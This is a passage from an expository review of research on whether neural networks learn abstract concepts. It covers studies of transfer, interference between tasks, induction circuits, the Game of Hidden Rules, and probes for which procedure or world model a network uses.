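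This seems to contradict An and colleagues, but the experiments also differ in other ways. Yamaguchi and colleagues used much less text than was used to train T5, and in the second stage they froze the layers between the input and output vocabularies, so new tokens had to work with those layers unchanged. Learning might carry over without shared tokens if the network could adjust all its weights, but the researchers leave that question open. Their result still makes it risky to say that An and colleagues' two languages share only their grammar, since T5 may have used a few familiar brackets and articles to identify where the old rules applied.

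### What exactly carries over?

Even when a network can't reuse a particular grammatical rule, earlier training may help it in other ways. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on English, German or Turkish, discarded everything tied to the vocabulary, and then trained them on new English text. They measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. After ten million words of new text, the best models first trained on English, German and Turkish had perplexities 45%, 35% and 37% lower, respectively, than models that started from random weights.

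Turkish helped about as much as German. Fittschen and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from an *induction circuit*, a mechanism for continuing repeated sequences. This is a much simpler explanation than the models having learned something common to all human grammar. If a text contains "a b c" and later "b" again, the circuit predicts "c". It consists of *attention heads*, the parts of a language model that bring information from one position in the text to another. One head marks each token with the token before it, so "c" carries the mark "after b". When "b" comes up again, a later head finds a token with that mark and copies it.

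To test this explanation, the researchers transplanted the first layer and six heads of the circuit from a trained model into one with otherwise random weights. After 30 million words, the new model had 79% of the full benefit, compared with 37% when the six heads were chosen at random from the same layers. Resetting the circuit and first layer in the trained model left only 6%. The researchers also built the circuit by hand, using a few measurements of the trained model but none of its weights, and the model with this circuit did as well as the fully trained one.

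The circuit is abstract in that it works for any token, whatever its meaning. But a tester would have been wrong to conclude from the faster learning that the model knew grammar. The advantage also shrank quickly once the models that started from random weights formed their own induction circuits, after about 15 to 30 million words.

In other cases, something closer to grammar may carry over. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) first trained language models on strings of brackets in which every opening bracket is eventually closed. A model with a billion weights then needed 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer than the 1.63 billion it took to reach the same level without the brackets. Random strings made later learning worse, so extra training alone doesn't explain the benefit. Strings that matched only the frequencies of short bracket sequences helped less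 than properly matched brackets. After training on English, the model also still relied on the attention heads that had mattered most for brackets. Fittschen and colleagues found no induction circuit in their own bracket-trained models, whose advantage was smaller but lasted longer. By 300 million words, training first on brackets had become better preparation for English than training first on English.

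An and colleagues had already traced their effect to attention heads. They disabled each of T5's 432 heads in turn and compared the damage on test sentences, which needed the grammar from task A, with the damage on sentences from B's training set. About a dozen heads stood out, mostly in the middle layers. In one version of the task, freezing the 36 highest-ranked heads while T5 learned B raised its score from 92.8% to 96.6%, presumably because the model could no longer overwrite them. Freezing 36 random heads changed almost nothing. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), which starts training on grid patterns that evolve by fixed rules, also found that resetting the attention weights removed more of the benefit than resetting any other part of the model.

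The size of such benefits depends on the baseline run. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced a 5.4% improvement in perplexity from training on grid patterns first, then gave the networks smaller random starting weights for their vocabulary. Both kinds of network improved, but the one without the grid patterns improved more and caught up, so some of the apparent transfer had only made up for poor starting weights. With the best starting weights for each method, brackets and grid patterns still helped when the networks then saw 50 or 100 million tokens of natural language, but not when they saw a billion. The benefit also varies by chance. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), some repeated runs of an identical set-up showed a gain and others a loss, although most of the small English models benefited.

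### Shapes in the other half of the grid

All these networks had further training before the test, which people often don't need. The psychologist Gary Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-old infants two minutes of syllables in a fixed pattern, such as ABA ("ga ti ga"). The infants could then tell ABA from ABB in new syllables. A network that Marcus trained on similar sequences could not. He argued that the pattern is a relation between variables (the first item is the same as the third, whatever it is) and that networks of this kind learn only associations between particular syllables.

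The arithmetic of training explains the network's failure. Training changes the weight w on an input x by

Δw = −η · δ · x

where η is a small constant and δ measures the error at the unit that receives the input. If x is always 0 in training, Δw is always 0 and the weight keeps its random starting value. Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, illustrate this with a network that learns to copy five-digit binary numbers. It trains only on even numbers, which end in 0, so it never learns what to do with a 1 at the end. It copied every even number correctly but only 12% of the odd ones.

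Huang, Huebner and Willits (2022), in *Generalization and Transfer Learning in Neural Networks*, tested a visual version of the problem. Their networks were shown an 8×8 grid containing one coloured shape made of one to four squares, and had to identify its shape, size and colour. During the first two million trials, shapes appeared in only one half of the grid. The networks classified them perfectly there, but were at chance on shape, size and colour when the same shapes appeared in the other half.

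No network of this design could have passed, whatever it had learned. Grey background squares were coded as 0, so the weights from the unused half of the grid stayed in their starting range of −0.01 to 0.01. A shape covers at most four squares with three colour values each, all +1 or −1, so a shape in that half could change the input to a hidden unit by at most 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. That changes the unit's output, which ranges from 0 to 1, by no more than 0.03, so the network responded almost as if the grid were empty.

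With further training on the whole grid, however, some pretrained networks named every shape in the new half correctly within 100,000 trials, while networks starting from random weights needed at least 600,000. Huang and colleagues conclude that the pretrained networks had learned abstract representations of the shapes and lacked only a way to apply them to new input. Willits makes the same argument in *Learning nonadjacent dependencies in thought, language, and action* (2013), a reply to Marcus. As Huang and colleagues describe that work, the network had stored the ABA pattern but had also learned never to predict syllables missing from its training. After a little practice with new syllables, it learned sequences faster if they followed the old pattern than if they broke it.

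Willits's evidence is stronger than the grid experiment's because he compared two later tasks that differed only in whether they fitted the old rule. The faster learning in the grid has a simpler explanation. While learning to name nine shapes, a network develops hidden patterns of activity and output weights that turn those patterns into names. In the new half of the grid, it only has to connect new pixels to the existing patterns. It might do this nearly as quickly if, say, the L-shape and T-shape swapped names in the new half. Without a comparison task like this, the experiment can't show that the network recognised the new L as the same shape as the old one.

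Huang and colleagues also left out one shape during the first stage. The networks never named the missing shape correctly, because training had taught them that its name was always wrong, but they identified its size and colour perfectly. This suggests that they had learned size and colour at least partly separately from shape. When the researchers added the missing shape, the pretrained networks learned its name after an average of about 233,000 trials, against 517,000 for networks without pretraining, a transfer ratio of 0.45. A single square took 50,000 trials with or without pretraining. The comparison somewhat favours the pretrained networks because they already knew the other eight shapes, while the others had to learn all nine at once.

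In their last experiment, the networks saw every shape everywhere in the grid, but only in half of its possible rotations and reflections. They named 73% of the new orientations correctly without further training, where guessing would give about 14%. No input or output was unfamiliar, so the remaining errors show a limit in what the networks had learned about shape. The networks reached 100% after about 350,000 more trials, compared with a million from a random start. Huang and colleagues point out that the networks still had to see each new variant more than 10,000 times, far more than a person would need.

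Some networks don't need the extra practice. Mitchell and Bowers made their network use the same weights for every digit position, as image-recognition networks commonly do for every part of a picture. It then copied all the odd numbers correctly. A similar network that used the same weights for every word told ABA from ABB in unfamiliar words 100% of the time, compared with 45% without the shared weights. Marcus's argument holds for networks that learn each weight separately, but not for neural networks in general. However, the researchers built in the rule that all positions or all words count alike, so the networks didn't learn it from the examples.

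### Unit tests for concepts

Successful transfer doesn't show whether a network uses its concepts to reach its answers. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) tried to test this directly. It started from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory that concepts are mental symbols that combine into larger ones. It turned several of his conditions into unit tests, the small checks programmers use to confirm that software behaves as specified. The pictures belonged to 18 classes with invented names, each a combination of a layout, a shape and a type of edge. A "dax", for instance, consists of ovals with clean edges in a horizontal row. The study tested five image networks, three of them pretrained on other pictures.

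*Grounding* requires a network to respond to the right features of the world. When the researchers changed one defining property of a picture, such as its layout, and kept everything else the same, the networks gave the right class about 98% of the time. In a harder version, each class had its own colour in 99% of the training pictures. The pretrained networks still scored about 75% on pictures that broke this link, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

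To test *reuse*, Lovering and Pavlick trained a simple detector to read the layout from a network's internal activity, using, for example, only pictures of clean-edged ovals, and then tried it on rectangles. The detector should still work if the network represents "vertical" the same way for every shape. Detectors trained on one such set of classes scored about 75% on unfamiliar combinations, and those trained on more varied classes did better, so the researchers counted the test as passed.

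The test of *modularity* erases one concept and checks whether the others remain. Lovering and Pavlick found the direction in the network's activity that best separated the layouts and removed it. The layout detector's accuracy then dropped to about chance or below, while the detectors for shape and edge mostly kept working. So the networks largely passed this test too.

All five networks failed on *causality*. If a network names a dax by recognising a horizontal row of clean-edged ovals, erasing its information about layout should make it confuse the dax with classes that differ only in layout. After the erasure, the networks still got the layout right far more often than chance. The classifier that named the pictures must have been using layout information that the erasure missed.

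Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a network might store "horizontal oval" as its own unit, alongside "horizontal" and "oval", and use that unit to name the picture. Their tool could also explain the result, since it removed only one direction, and only from the final layer. Removing more directions damaged every concept at once. Their result therefore doesn't show that the concepts play no part in the networks' answers. Disabling T5's attention heads and transplanting the induction circuit also tested causality, and those changes did affect performance.

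### Immediate use or faster learning?

"Carrying over" means something different in each of the three main studies. For Lovering and Pavlick, it means a detector trained on some combinations works on others without any further learning by the network. Huang and colleagues count how many fewer trials a network needs to learn new material. An and colleagues measure how well a model handles sentences that its training on the new words did not prepare it for.

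Immediate use is closest to the ordinary idea of having a concept, since a child who has learned addition can do new sums without retraining. But the test can be impossible for a network to pass for reasons unrelated to the concept, as in the unused half of the grid, or easy to pass because the designers built the answer in. Results can also depend on how familiar the output looks. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that language models given tasks resembling invented languages had more trouble when the correct output had unfamiliar spelling, punctuation or word boundaries. By the paper's measures, some models showed no sign of following the rules.

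Faster learning is a more sensitive measure, but it is weaker evidence of what the network learned. A copying circuit can produce it, and it can also appear because the baseline run had badly chosen starting weights.

An and colleagues' design avoids most of these problems by splitting the later task in two. The training sentences in task B teach the model the new words, and the test then requires kinds of sentence it has seen only in task A. A model therefore can't fail just because the words are unfamiliar, and learning them quickly is not enough to pass. In the grid of shapes, a network could likewise learn all nine shapes in the bottom half, practise eight of them in the top half, and then try to name the ninth there. If it had only connected new pixels to old names, it should fail, because it would never have seen the ninth shape in those pixels. If it had learned to recognise shapes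 wherever they appear, it should name the ninth correctly the first time.

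## Does interference between tasks show that a concept was learned?

Earlier learning sometimes makes a later task harder. Mathew and colleagues suggest that this interference can be evidence that a network has learned something abstract, and that it is sometimes better evidence than one task making a similar task easier. The reasoning seems to be that scattered details stored from one task would not consistently affect how the network learns a different one. If learning rules of one kind regularly slows the learning of rules of another kind, the network has probably learned something that the rules within each kind have in common.

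### The Game of Hidden Rules

The evidence comes from a puzzle that both people and programs can play. The board is six squares by six, with a bucket at each corner. Each round starts with nine pieces on random squares, and each piece has one of four shapes and one of four colours. The player chooses a piece and a bucket. The game then accepts the move and removes the piece, or rejects the move, according to a rule that the player never sees. The round ends when the board is empty. A program scores 0 for an accepted move and −1 for a rejected one, and learns only from these scores.

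Some rules stay fixed during a round, such as one that gives each colour its own bucket. Others depend on earlier moves, such as one that makes the player fill the buckets in clockwise order. *Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Human Learning using the Game of Hidden Rules* (2023) calls this second kind non-stationary and notes that they advance only after a successful move. Mathew and colleagues therefore show the network its last six successful moves along with the current board.

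The game has an advantage over labelled photographs because the tester knows the correct rule exactly. *Toward a Metrology for Artificial Intelligence*, by the same team (Mathew, Wang and colleagues, 2025), points out that researchers know the right label for each photograph but not what about the photograph makes that label right.

### Two ways of presenting the board

Mathew and colleagues gave the same type of network the board in two forms. In the position encoding, the network receives eight maps of the board, one for each colour and shape. A red square in the top left corner puts a 1 in that corner of both the "red" map and the "square" map, and the network has to infer that the two 1s belong to the same piece. To move, it chooses one of 36 squares and one of four buckets, which makes 144 possible outputs.

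In the object encoding, the network receives a list of numbers for each piece, giving its colour, shape, row and column. It chooses one of nine pieces and one of four buckets, so it has only 36 possible outputs.

The encoding strongly affects which rules are easy. The table gives the median number of moves that networks with random starting weights made before a streak of correct moves.

| Rule | Position encoding | Object encoding |
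|---|---|---|
| Each piece goes to the nearest bucket | 273 | 667 |
| Remove pieces in reading order, into any bucket | 1,071 | 689 |
| Reading order and nearest bucket | 1,189 | 2,478 |
| Each colour has its own bucket | 9,527 | 565 |
| Fill the buckets clockwise | 32,638 | 738 |

With the position encoding, "put the red piece in bucket 0" is a different output for every square the piece might be on. This probably explains much of why the colour rule took 17 times as many moves with it as with the object encoding.

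### Help within families and harm between them

The first transfer experiments used thirteen simple rules in four families. Five rules concerned the order of the buckets, four gave each colour or shape its own bucket, two depended on the quarter of the board a piece was in, and two used reading order. The researchers calculated transfer ratios for pairs of these rules, using five trained networks for each earlier rule.

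With the object encoding, learning one rule mostly helped with others in the same family. Bucket-order rules helped one another, as did colour and shape rules, and the two quarter-of-the-board rules helped each other a little. Rules from different families often interfered. Learning a bucket order tended to slow the learning of colour and shape rules, and vice versa.

With the position encoding, the results were much less regular. Two shape rules strongly helped each other, as did some pairs of bucket-order rules. But earlier training could make the clockwise rule faster or much slower to learn, depending on which of the five trained networks the researchers started from. Training first on rules about quarters of the board made the clockwise rule severely slower to learn.

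### Learning a compound rule from its parts

In the second set of experiments, networks learned two simple rules one after the other and then a compound rule. One compound rule combined reading order with the nearest bucket. The other combined colours with bucket order, so the player had to put a red piece in bucket 0, then a blue one in bucket 1, a black one in bucket 2 and a yellow one in bucket 3, and then start again with red. The table gives Mathew and colleagues' transfer ratios.

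| Compound rule | Learned first | Object encoding | Position encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading order + nearest bucket | Both parts | About 0.2 | Mostly close to 1 |
| Colour + bucket order | Both parts | About 0.5 | Strong gain |
| Colour + bucket order | Colour part only | Substantial gain | About 0.13 |
| Colour + bucket order | Order part only | Above 1.7 | Small gain |
| Colour + bucket order | Unrelated rules | Above 3 in several cases | Mostly 1.2 to 1.8 |

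The first row is good evidence that the object-encoded networks could reuse what they had learned. A ratio of 0.2 means about 500 moves if the baseline was the 2,478 moves in the earlier table. That is less than half of what the position-encoded networks needed, even though those networks had learned this compound faster from scratch.

The harm from learning only the order part is harder to explain. On a full board there are 36 possible moves, and when it is red's turn an average of 2.25 of them are correct, or one in sixteen. A network that has mastered bucket order chooses only bucket 0, which leaves nine moves, so a quarter of its choices would be correct. A network that has mastered the colour rule chooses the right bucket for each of the nine pieces, so it would also be correct a quarter of the time. Both parts therefore give the same head start, but with the object encoding, learning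 the colour rule helped and learning bucket order did harm. Learning to ignore colour while training on bucket order would not explain the difference, because a network trained on colour could just as easily have learned to ignore order.

The most recent rule can also matter more than the earlier one. In 2025, Mathew and colleagues found that networks lost much of the benefit of learning both parts of a compound rule when they learned a third rule before the compound. In another case, the compound combined clockwise order with the nearest bucket. Object-encoded networks that had learned reading order and then the nearest bucket did almost as well as those that had learned both parts of the compound, but networks that learned the same two rules in the opposite order gained only moderately. Some poor results after mixed training may therefore come from forgetting the useful part rather than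 from the other rule interfering with the compound.

"Unrelated" is also imprecise. For the compound of reading order and nearest bucket, several sequences that included neither part still helped the object-encoded networks. These sequences used rules such as reverse reading order, which belongs to the same family as reading order.

### Is interference evidence of abstraction?

Mathew and colleagues make their claim about interference most directly for the position encoding, where they say harm between different rules is better evidence of abstraction than transfer between similar rules, which gives little support. For the object encoding, they argue that strong help and strong harm both come from having learned abstract relations.

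Interference alone is weak evidence, because a network that had stored separate links would also show it. If a network has learned to put red pieces in bucket 0 and a new rule sends them to bucket 1, it has to unlearn the old link whether or not it has a concept of colour. Checking whether the interference is greatest where the most links change can distinguish the two cases.

The rule definitions allow a rough check of this. Judging by their names, the two colour rules disagree on the bucket for every colour, so none of the old answers remain correct when a network switches between them. The same is true when it switches from clockwise to counterclockwise order, because the next bucket is always different. When it switches from clockwise order to a colour rule, about a quarter of its old choices are still correct by chance. Switching between colour rules should therefore be harder for a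 network with only separate links than switching from clockwise order to a colour rule. With the object encoding, however, colour rules helped each other, while bucket-order rules often slowed colour rules.

The logic is the same as in the Kendlers' experiments with children and cups. Accidental rewards are a problem here too, because a quarter of the old choices still succeed after a switch from bucket order to colour. But accidental rewards can't explain why learning one colour rule first makes the next faster to learn than starting from random weights. A network that starts with entirely wrong answers is at a disadvantage compared with one that guesses, unless it has kept something useful. The help between colour rules with no answers in common is therefore better evidence of abstraction than the harm from learning bucket order first. That harm is still a useful control, because if the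 networks had only learned how to play the game, such as how to read the list of pieces, learning bucket order should have helped with colour rules too.

The knowledge that carried over may be fairly modest, such as the fact that colour matters and position does not. The object encoding also makes this easier to learn. It gives the network each piece's colour as a separate set of inputs, which means the researchers supplied part of the abstraction.

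The argument is weakest for the position encoding, where Mathew and colleagues make it most directly. With this encoding, the clearest harm was to learning the clockwise rule. Networks sometimes took longer to relearn this rule than to learn it from scratch, so the cause may not be a conflict between concepts. A useful control would first train networks on a rule with no pattern, such as one that assigns an arbitrary bucket to each of the 576 combinations of colour, shape and square. If this slowed later learning as much as a bucket-order rule did, interference would be weak evidence of abstraction.

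### Problems with the comparison

Transfer ratios can make the object encoding look more sensitive to interference than it is, because its baselines are often much shorter. Suppose an earlier rule delays learning the clockwise rule by 1,476 moves. With the object encoding, the total would rise from 738 to 2,214 moves, a ratio of 3, but with the position encoding it would rise from 32,638 to 34,114, a ratio of only 1.05. The published results don't include baselines for the compound of colour and bucket order, so it is hard to tell how much short baselines contributed to ratios above 3.

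The ratio of 0.13 also fits poorly with the general claim that the position encoding produces weaker transfer, because it is a larger improvement than the object-encoded networks made on the same compound even after learning both parts. One likely reason is that the colour rule is so hard to learn with the position encoding that a network that already knows the rule has done most of the learning the compound requires.

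The first streak of correct moves can be a misleading measure for hard rules, because it can evidently come long before a network follows the rule reliably. On one rule that required shapes in a fixed order, position-encoded networks first produced a streak after 2,377 moves, but they took 14,145 rounds to bring their average error rate below the researchers' threshold. Each round needs at least nine moves, so this was more than 127,000 moves.

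Mathew and colleagues also grouped the rules twice, once by how learning each rule affected later learning of the others and once by how earlier learning of the others affected it. They compared the two groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The index was 0.633 for the object encoding and 0.168 for the position encoding, and they take this as a sign that the object-encoded networks organised the rules more coherently.

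This analysis has two weaknesses. The researchers did not test every pair of rules and filled the gaps with averages, so part of each rule's profile came from results for other pairs. They also compared rules by the number of moves gained or lost, without dividing by the baseline. With the position encoding, the most a network could gain was 273 moves on the nearest-bucket rule but 32,638 on the clockwise rule, so the clockwise rule could look different from the rest of its family because of scale alone. The limits were much closer with the object encoding, at 667 and 738.

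The researchers tested generalisation separately, with a different distribution shift for each encoding. Position-encoded networks trained with pieces on only the white squares of a checkerboard, and their error rate typically rose from 25–35% to 55–75% when pieces could be on any square. Object-encoded networks trained with nine pieces and also did worse when tested with sixteen, especially on rules about order. Because the shifts differed, these results can't show which encoding generalises better.

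The 2025 report by Mathew and colleagues did use the checkerboard for both. It gives the percentage of the networks' errors that occurred on boards with new positions. This was usually 50 to 75% with the position encoding and 49 to 55% with the object encoding. For the two rules about quarters of the board, it was 99 to 100% with the position encoding and 65% with the object encoding.

Even this comparison favours the object encoding for a reason unrelated to concepts. The white squares of a checkerboard cover every row and column, so an object-encoded network receives every row and column number in training. In a position-encoded network, the inputs for the black squares were always 0 during training, and the network never had to produce moves from those squares. It faces much the same obstacle as the networks that Huang and colleagues tested on shapes in an unused half of a grid.

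Mathew and colleagues describe all their work as exploratory. They made hundreds of comparisons with few independent runs, and say they cannot attach a level of confidence to any of their conclusions.

### Why partly similar tasks can interfere most

Learning task B after task A can be slower than learning B from scratch, and it can damage performance on A, which researchers call *forgetting*. Both problems are often worst when the tasks have something in common.

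Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, studied interference between tasks in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. A small student network learns to copy a teacher network's outputs on random inputs, then learns to copy a second teacher. In the simplest version, each teacher has one hidden unit and the student has two, with separate output weights for each task, so the student could in principle copy both teachers perfectly. The similarity of the tasks, V, is the cosine of the angle between the two teachers' input weights, which is 0 for unrelated teachers and 1 for identical ones.

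The student forgot most at intermediate values of V. Students whose two teachers were more similar improved faster on the second task just after the switch, but later only those with nearly unrelated teachers reached a very low error. The others stopped improving at a higher error, although a student starting from random weights would have learned the second task without difficulty.

*Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, 2022) explains the forgetting by what happens to individual units. During the first task, one of the student's units learns to match the teacher and the other stays nearly idle. If the second task is unrelated, the trained unit is of little use, so the idle one learns the new task and the network can still perform the first. If the second task is identical, the trained unit can do both. If the tasks are partly similar, the trained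 unit is already partly right for the new task, so training adjusts it and uses the idle unit to make up the difference, but adjusting the trained unit makes the network worse at the first task.

As a rough illustration, suppose the amount by which the trained unit moves is proportional to V, and the damage from each unit of movement is proportional to 1 − V. The total damage is then proportional to V(1 − V), which is 0.09 when V is 0.1 or 0.9, and 0.25 when V is 0.5. The real equations are more complicated, but Lee and colleagues found that when the tasks were more similar, the trained unit started to move faster and reusing it did less damage.

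They found a similar pattern in a network that classified pictures of clothing. The network relied mostly on one or two units for the first task, and it generally relied more on those same units for the second task when the two tasks were more similar.

Mixing examples of the first task into training on the second did not solve the problem. With this mixed training, students with partly similar teachers did worse on both tasks than students that restarted from random weights at the switch.

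These results weaken the case for treating interference as a sign of abstraction. The inputs in this model are random numbers and each teacher is a single unit, so there is very little for the student to form a concept of, yet interference still varies systematically with the relation between the tasks. Interference shows that two tasks compete for the same parts of a network, which may or may not represent something abstract.

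Interference also depends on which part of the tasks is similar. Lee and colleagues give the example of sorting handwritten digits into odd and even, then into low and high. Both tasks can use the same features of the pictures but need different answers. Counting blue squares and then red circles needs different features, but the network can turn them into a count in the same way. *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning* analyses a linear model and finds that similar input features with dissimilar answers are disastrous for both learning the new task and remembering the old one, while dissimilar features with similar answers are fairly harmless.

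The object-encoded networks in the Game of Hidden Rules learned the second of two colour rules faster, even though the rules used entirely different buckets. The previous result suggests the rules should interfere badly, since the boards look the same and all the answers change. These networks were not linear, and may have been able to keep a step that picks out colour while replacing the answers.

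### Do people show the same interference?

People can also find two tasks harder to learn because the tasks are alike. Menghi, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, had 54 people learn to predict whether imaginary seeds would grow or die. For one kind of seed, the answer depended on the amounts of sun and water, shown by how dark their symbols were. For the other, it depended on the seed's position on the screen. Both kinds of information appeared every time, and the seed's colour indicated which to use. The two tasks alternated throughout training.

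For half the participants, the two tasks had the same structure. For example, if a seed needed more water than sun, the other kind might need to be further along one axis of the screen than along the other. For the rest, the second task reversed this relation. The researchers expected the shared structure to help, but that group got 60.4% of answers right during training, compared with 66.6% in the other group. Guessing would give 50%.

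Recordings of the brain's magnetic fields suggested a reason. During training, people in the same-structure group had similar patterns of brain activity for corresponding examples from the two tasks. In a later test without feedback, these patterns had become dissimilar, as they were in the other group, and the difference in accuracy was no longer statistically significant.

Menghi and colleagues then trained small networks on simplified versions of the tasks, with 50 runs for each condition. When the two tasks used separate input features, a shared structure did not affect learning speed. When the features partly overlapped, networks learned tasks with the same structure more slowly, as people had. When the features were identical, a shared structure made learning much faster, because the networks could solve both tasks as one without using the cue. The result in people therefore fits a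 network whose features partly overlap, but the researchers chose the amount of overlap to reproduce that result and did not measure the overlap independently.

The timing of training may also matter. Menghi and colleagues contrast their findings with a study by Holton and colleagues, in which people and networks learned one task before starting the next. Both learned a similar second task faster by reusing what they knew, but this interfered with their knowledge of the first task. They kept dissimilar tasks more separate, with less interference. Menghi and colleagues mixed the tasks from the start, so their participants could not master one before reusing it. Their experiment also had no group that learned only one task, so the gap of about six percentage points could mean that the shared structure did harm, that the reversed structure helped, or both.

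The group with more interference did not seem to understand the tasks any better or worse. In the final test, both groups did about equally well on new examples, averaging 66% correct. People can evidently learn a rule well enough to apply it to new cases whether or not a second task has interfered with learning it.

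## Can new tasks reveal the rule or world model a network uses?

When learning one task helps or interferes with learning a later one, this indicates that something carried over, but it doesn't identify which rule the network follows when several rules give the same answers. To identify the rule, a tester needs new tasks that are easy under one rule and hard under another. Researchers have tried this with rules ranging from a line of algebra to the law of gravity.

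### One hundred networks that compute 2x + 2

Morrison and colleagues ran their algebra test on 100 small networks, each with three hidden layers and different random starting weights. The networks first learned to compute 2x + 2 for inputs between −50 and 50. This function can be computed by doubling first, written 2·x + 2, or by adding first, written 2·(x + 1). The table shows how each method would have to change to compute four other functions.

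| New function | Starting from 2·x + 2 | Starting from 2·(x + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4x + 2 | 4·x + 2 (one change) | 4·(x + 0.5) (two changes) |
| 4x + 4 | 4·x + 4 (two changes) | 4·(x + 1) (one change) |
| 8x + 2 | 8·x + 2 (one change) | 8·(x + 0.25) (two changes) |
| 8x + 8 | 8·x + 8 (two changes) | 8·(x + 1) (one change) |

A network that had memorised each answer separately would have to change every answer to learn either function in a pair. Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, therefore expects it to learn both equally fast.

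The researchers trained copies of each network on six such pairs, with slopes of 4, 8, 10, 12, 16 and 20. They counted a network as learning one function faster if its error on that function was lower in more than 60% of the early batches (small groups of training examples). If at least five of the six pairs indicated the same procedure, they classified the network as using that procedure. By this measure, 13 networks used 2·x + 2, 54 used 2·(x + 1), and 33 fitted neither.

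If each pair were a coin flip, the six pairs would have 2⁶ = 64 equally likely outcomes. At least five pairs would favour 2·x + 2 in seven of these outcomes (one with all six and six with exactly five), and at least five would favour 2·(x + 1) in another seven. So 14/64, or 21.9%, of networks would be classified by chance, which is about 22 of the 100. The probability of 67 or more being classified by chance is below 10⁻¹³.

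This rules out luck, but a network could learn the same side of every pair faster for some reason other than its procedure. In all six pairs, the first function has a constant of 2 and the second has a constant equal to the slope. A network whose constant term adjusts quickly might learn the second function faster in every pair, whichever procedure it used. Morrison and colleagues added two more pairs and reclassified the networks using every possible set of six pairs from the eight. The classifications agreed about 85% of the time, but the new pairs had the same form as the old ones.

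No other method recovered the two groups reliably. A network's accuracy did not predict its group, either on the original inputs or on inputs up to 600. Activity was no more similar between networks in the same group than between networks in different groups, and weights were only slightly more similar. The researchers also trained classifiers to predict a network's group from its 101 weights and constants. Across 100 splits of the networks into training and test sets, the best result was 65% accuracy, compared with 54% for always guessing the largest group.

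Researchers could read the intermediate values 2x and x + 1 perfectly from every hidden layer. This doesn't help identify which procedure the network uses, because anyone who can read x from a layer can compute both values from it.

### Joint or separate detectors for shapes

Two further experiments used pictures. In the first, 60 image networks learned to label squares, circles, ellipses and capsules of varying size and brightness. The researchers divided the shapes into two groups, coded −1 and 1, and set the label to 1 whenever

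shape group × (object brightness + background brightness + area) > 0

As with the cats and cars, a network could use one joint detector for both shapes in a group or a separate detector for each. A network with separate detectors should more easily learn labels that regroup the shapes, while one with joint detectors should more easily learn labels that keep the groups but reverse the effect of, say, background brightness.

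By this test, 29 networks had joint detectors, 24 had separate ones and 7 fitted neither description. In the second experiment, which used pictures of three-dimensional objects and a more complicated formula, 20 had joint detectors, 36 had separate ones and 4 fitted neither. As with the algebra, accuracy, activity and weights did not reliably predict which group a network fell into.

One of these null results fits the interpretation poorly. A joint detector for squares and circles would not need to distinguish them, yet the researchers could identify individual shapes about as well from the activity of "joint" networks as from that of "separate" ones. Other parts of the network might have kept the information, but the result provides no independent evidence that the joint detectors exist.

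### A verdict that depends on the learning rule

Morrison and colleagues then built a network simple enough to understand completely. It multiplies its input, x, by one weight, w, multiplies a constant 1 by another weight, b, and adds the results. Both weights are 2, so judging by its parts, the network doubles x and then adds 2.

Under ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the error, the network learned 4x + 2 faster than 4x + 4, which is consistent with its structure. A second learning rule also penalised the distance between the weights, |w − b|. This penalty is 0 for 4x + 4, where w = b = 4, and 2 for 4x + 2, where w = 4 and b = 2. Under this rule, the network learned 4x + 4 faster, so the transfer test attributed 2·(x + 1) to it, even though the network was the same before the new training began.

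The researchers see a dilemma about what determines which procedure a network uses. If the network's parts determine it, the transfer test gave the wrong answer here, and nothing in the parts confirms the test's answers in the three experiments, though better ways of examining the parts might still show that the test was right. If the speed of learning determines it, a network can follow a procedure without having parts that correspond to its steps, and the procedure depends partly on how the network will learn in future. Morrison's 2024 proposal takes this second view and accepts that consequence.

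The second view is coherent, but it makes the test evidence of how a network will adapt rather than how it produces its present answers. Learning speed can be used directly to judge how the network will adapt, provided the learning rule stays the same. Explaining its present answers requires other evidence, because changing the learning rule cannot alter a calculation the network has already performed.

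### The inductive bias probe

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses new tasks to test whether a network that predicts sequences well has also learned a *world model*. A world model is an internal account of the states and laws behind the data, as opposed to a record of which outputs follow which inputs. The paper's example is the step from Kepler, who could predict where planets would be, to Newton, whose laws explained the orbits and also applied to many other problems.

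Their *inductive bias probe* starts from a proposed world model that assigns a state to every input. In a board game, for instance, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board. The researchers give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and train a copy of the network on a small number of labelled inputs. They repeat this with many sets of random labels, then examine what the copies predict for other inputs. There is no single correct way to extend random labels to new states, so they measure whether the predictions treat inputs in the same state alike. Two scores capture this:

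- same-state score = the share of same-state pairs that receive the same prediction
- different-state score = 1 − the share of different-state pairs that receive the same prediction

In an invented example, a counter starts at position 1 on a line and can move right or stay. Four inputs lead to two positions, and four copies of a network learn from four sets of labels.

| Input | Position | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 |
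|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B: right, stay | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C: right, right | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D: right, right, stay | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The network treats D like B, perhaps because both end in "stay". A and B share a position and agree in all four copies. C and D also share a position but agree in only two, so the same-state score is 6/8 = 0.75. The other four pairs have different positions. A and C agree in two copies, as do B and C, while A and D agree in all four, as do B and D. That makes 12 agreements out of 16, so the different-state score is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

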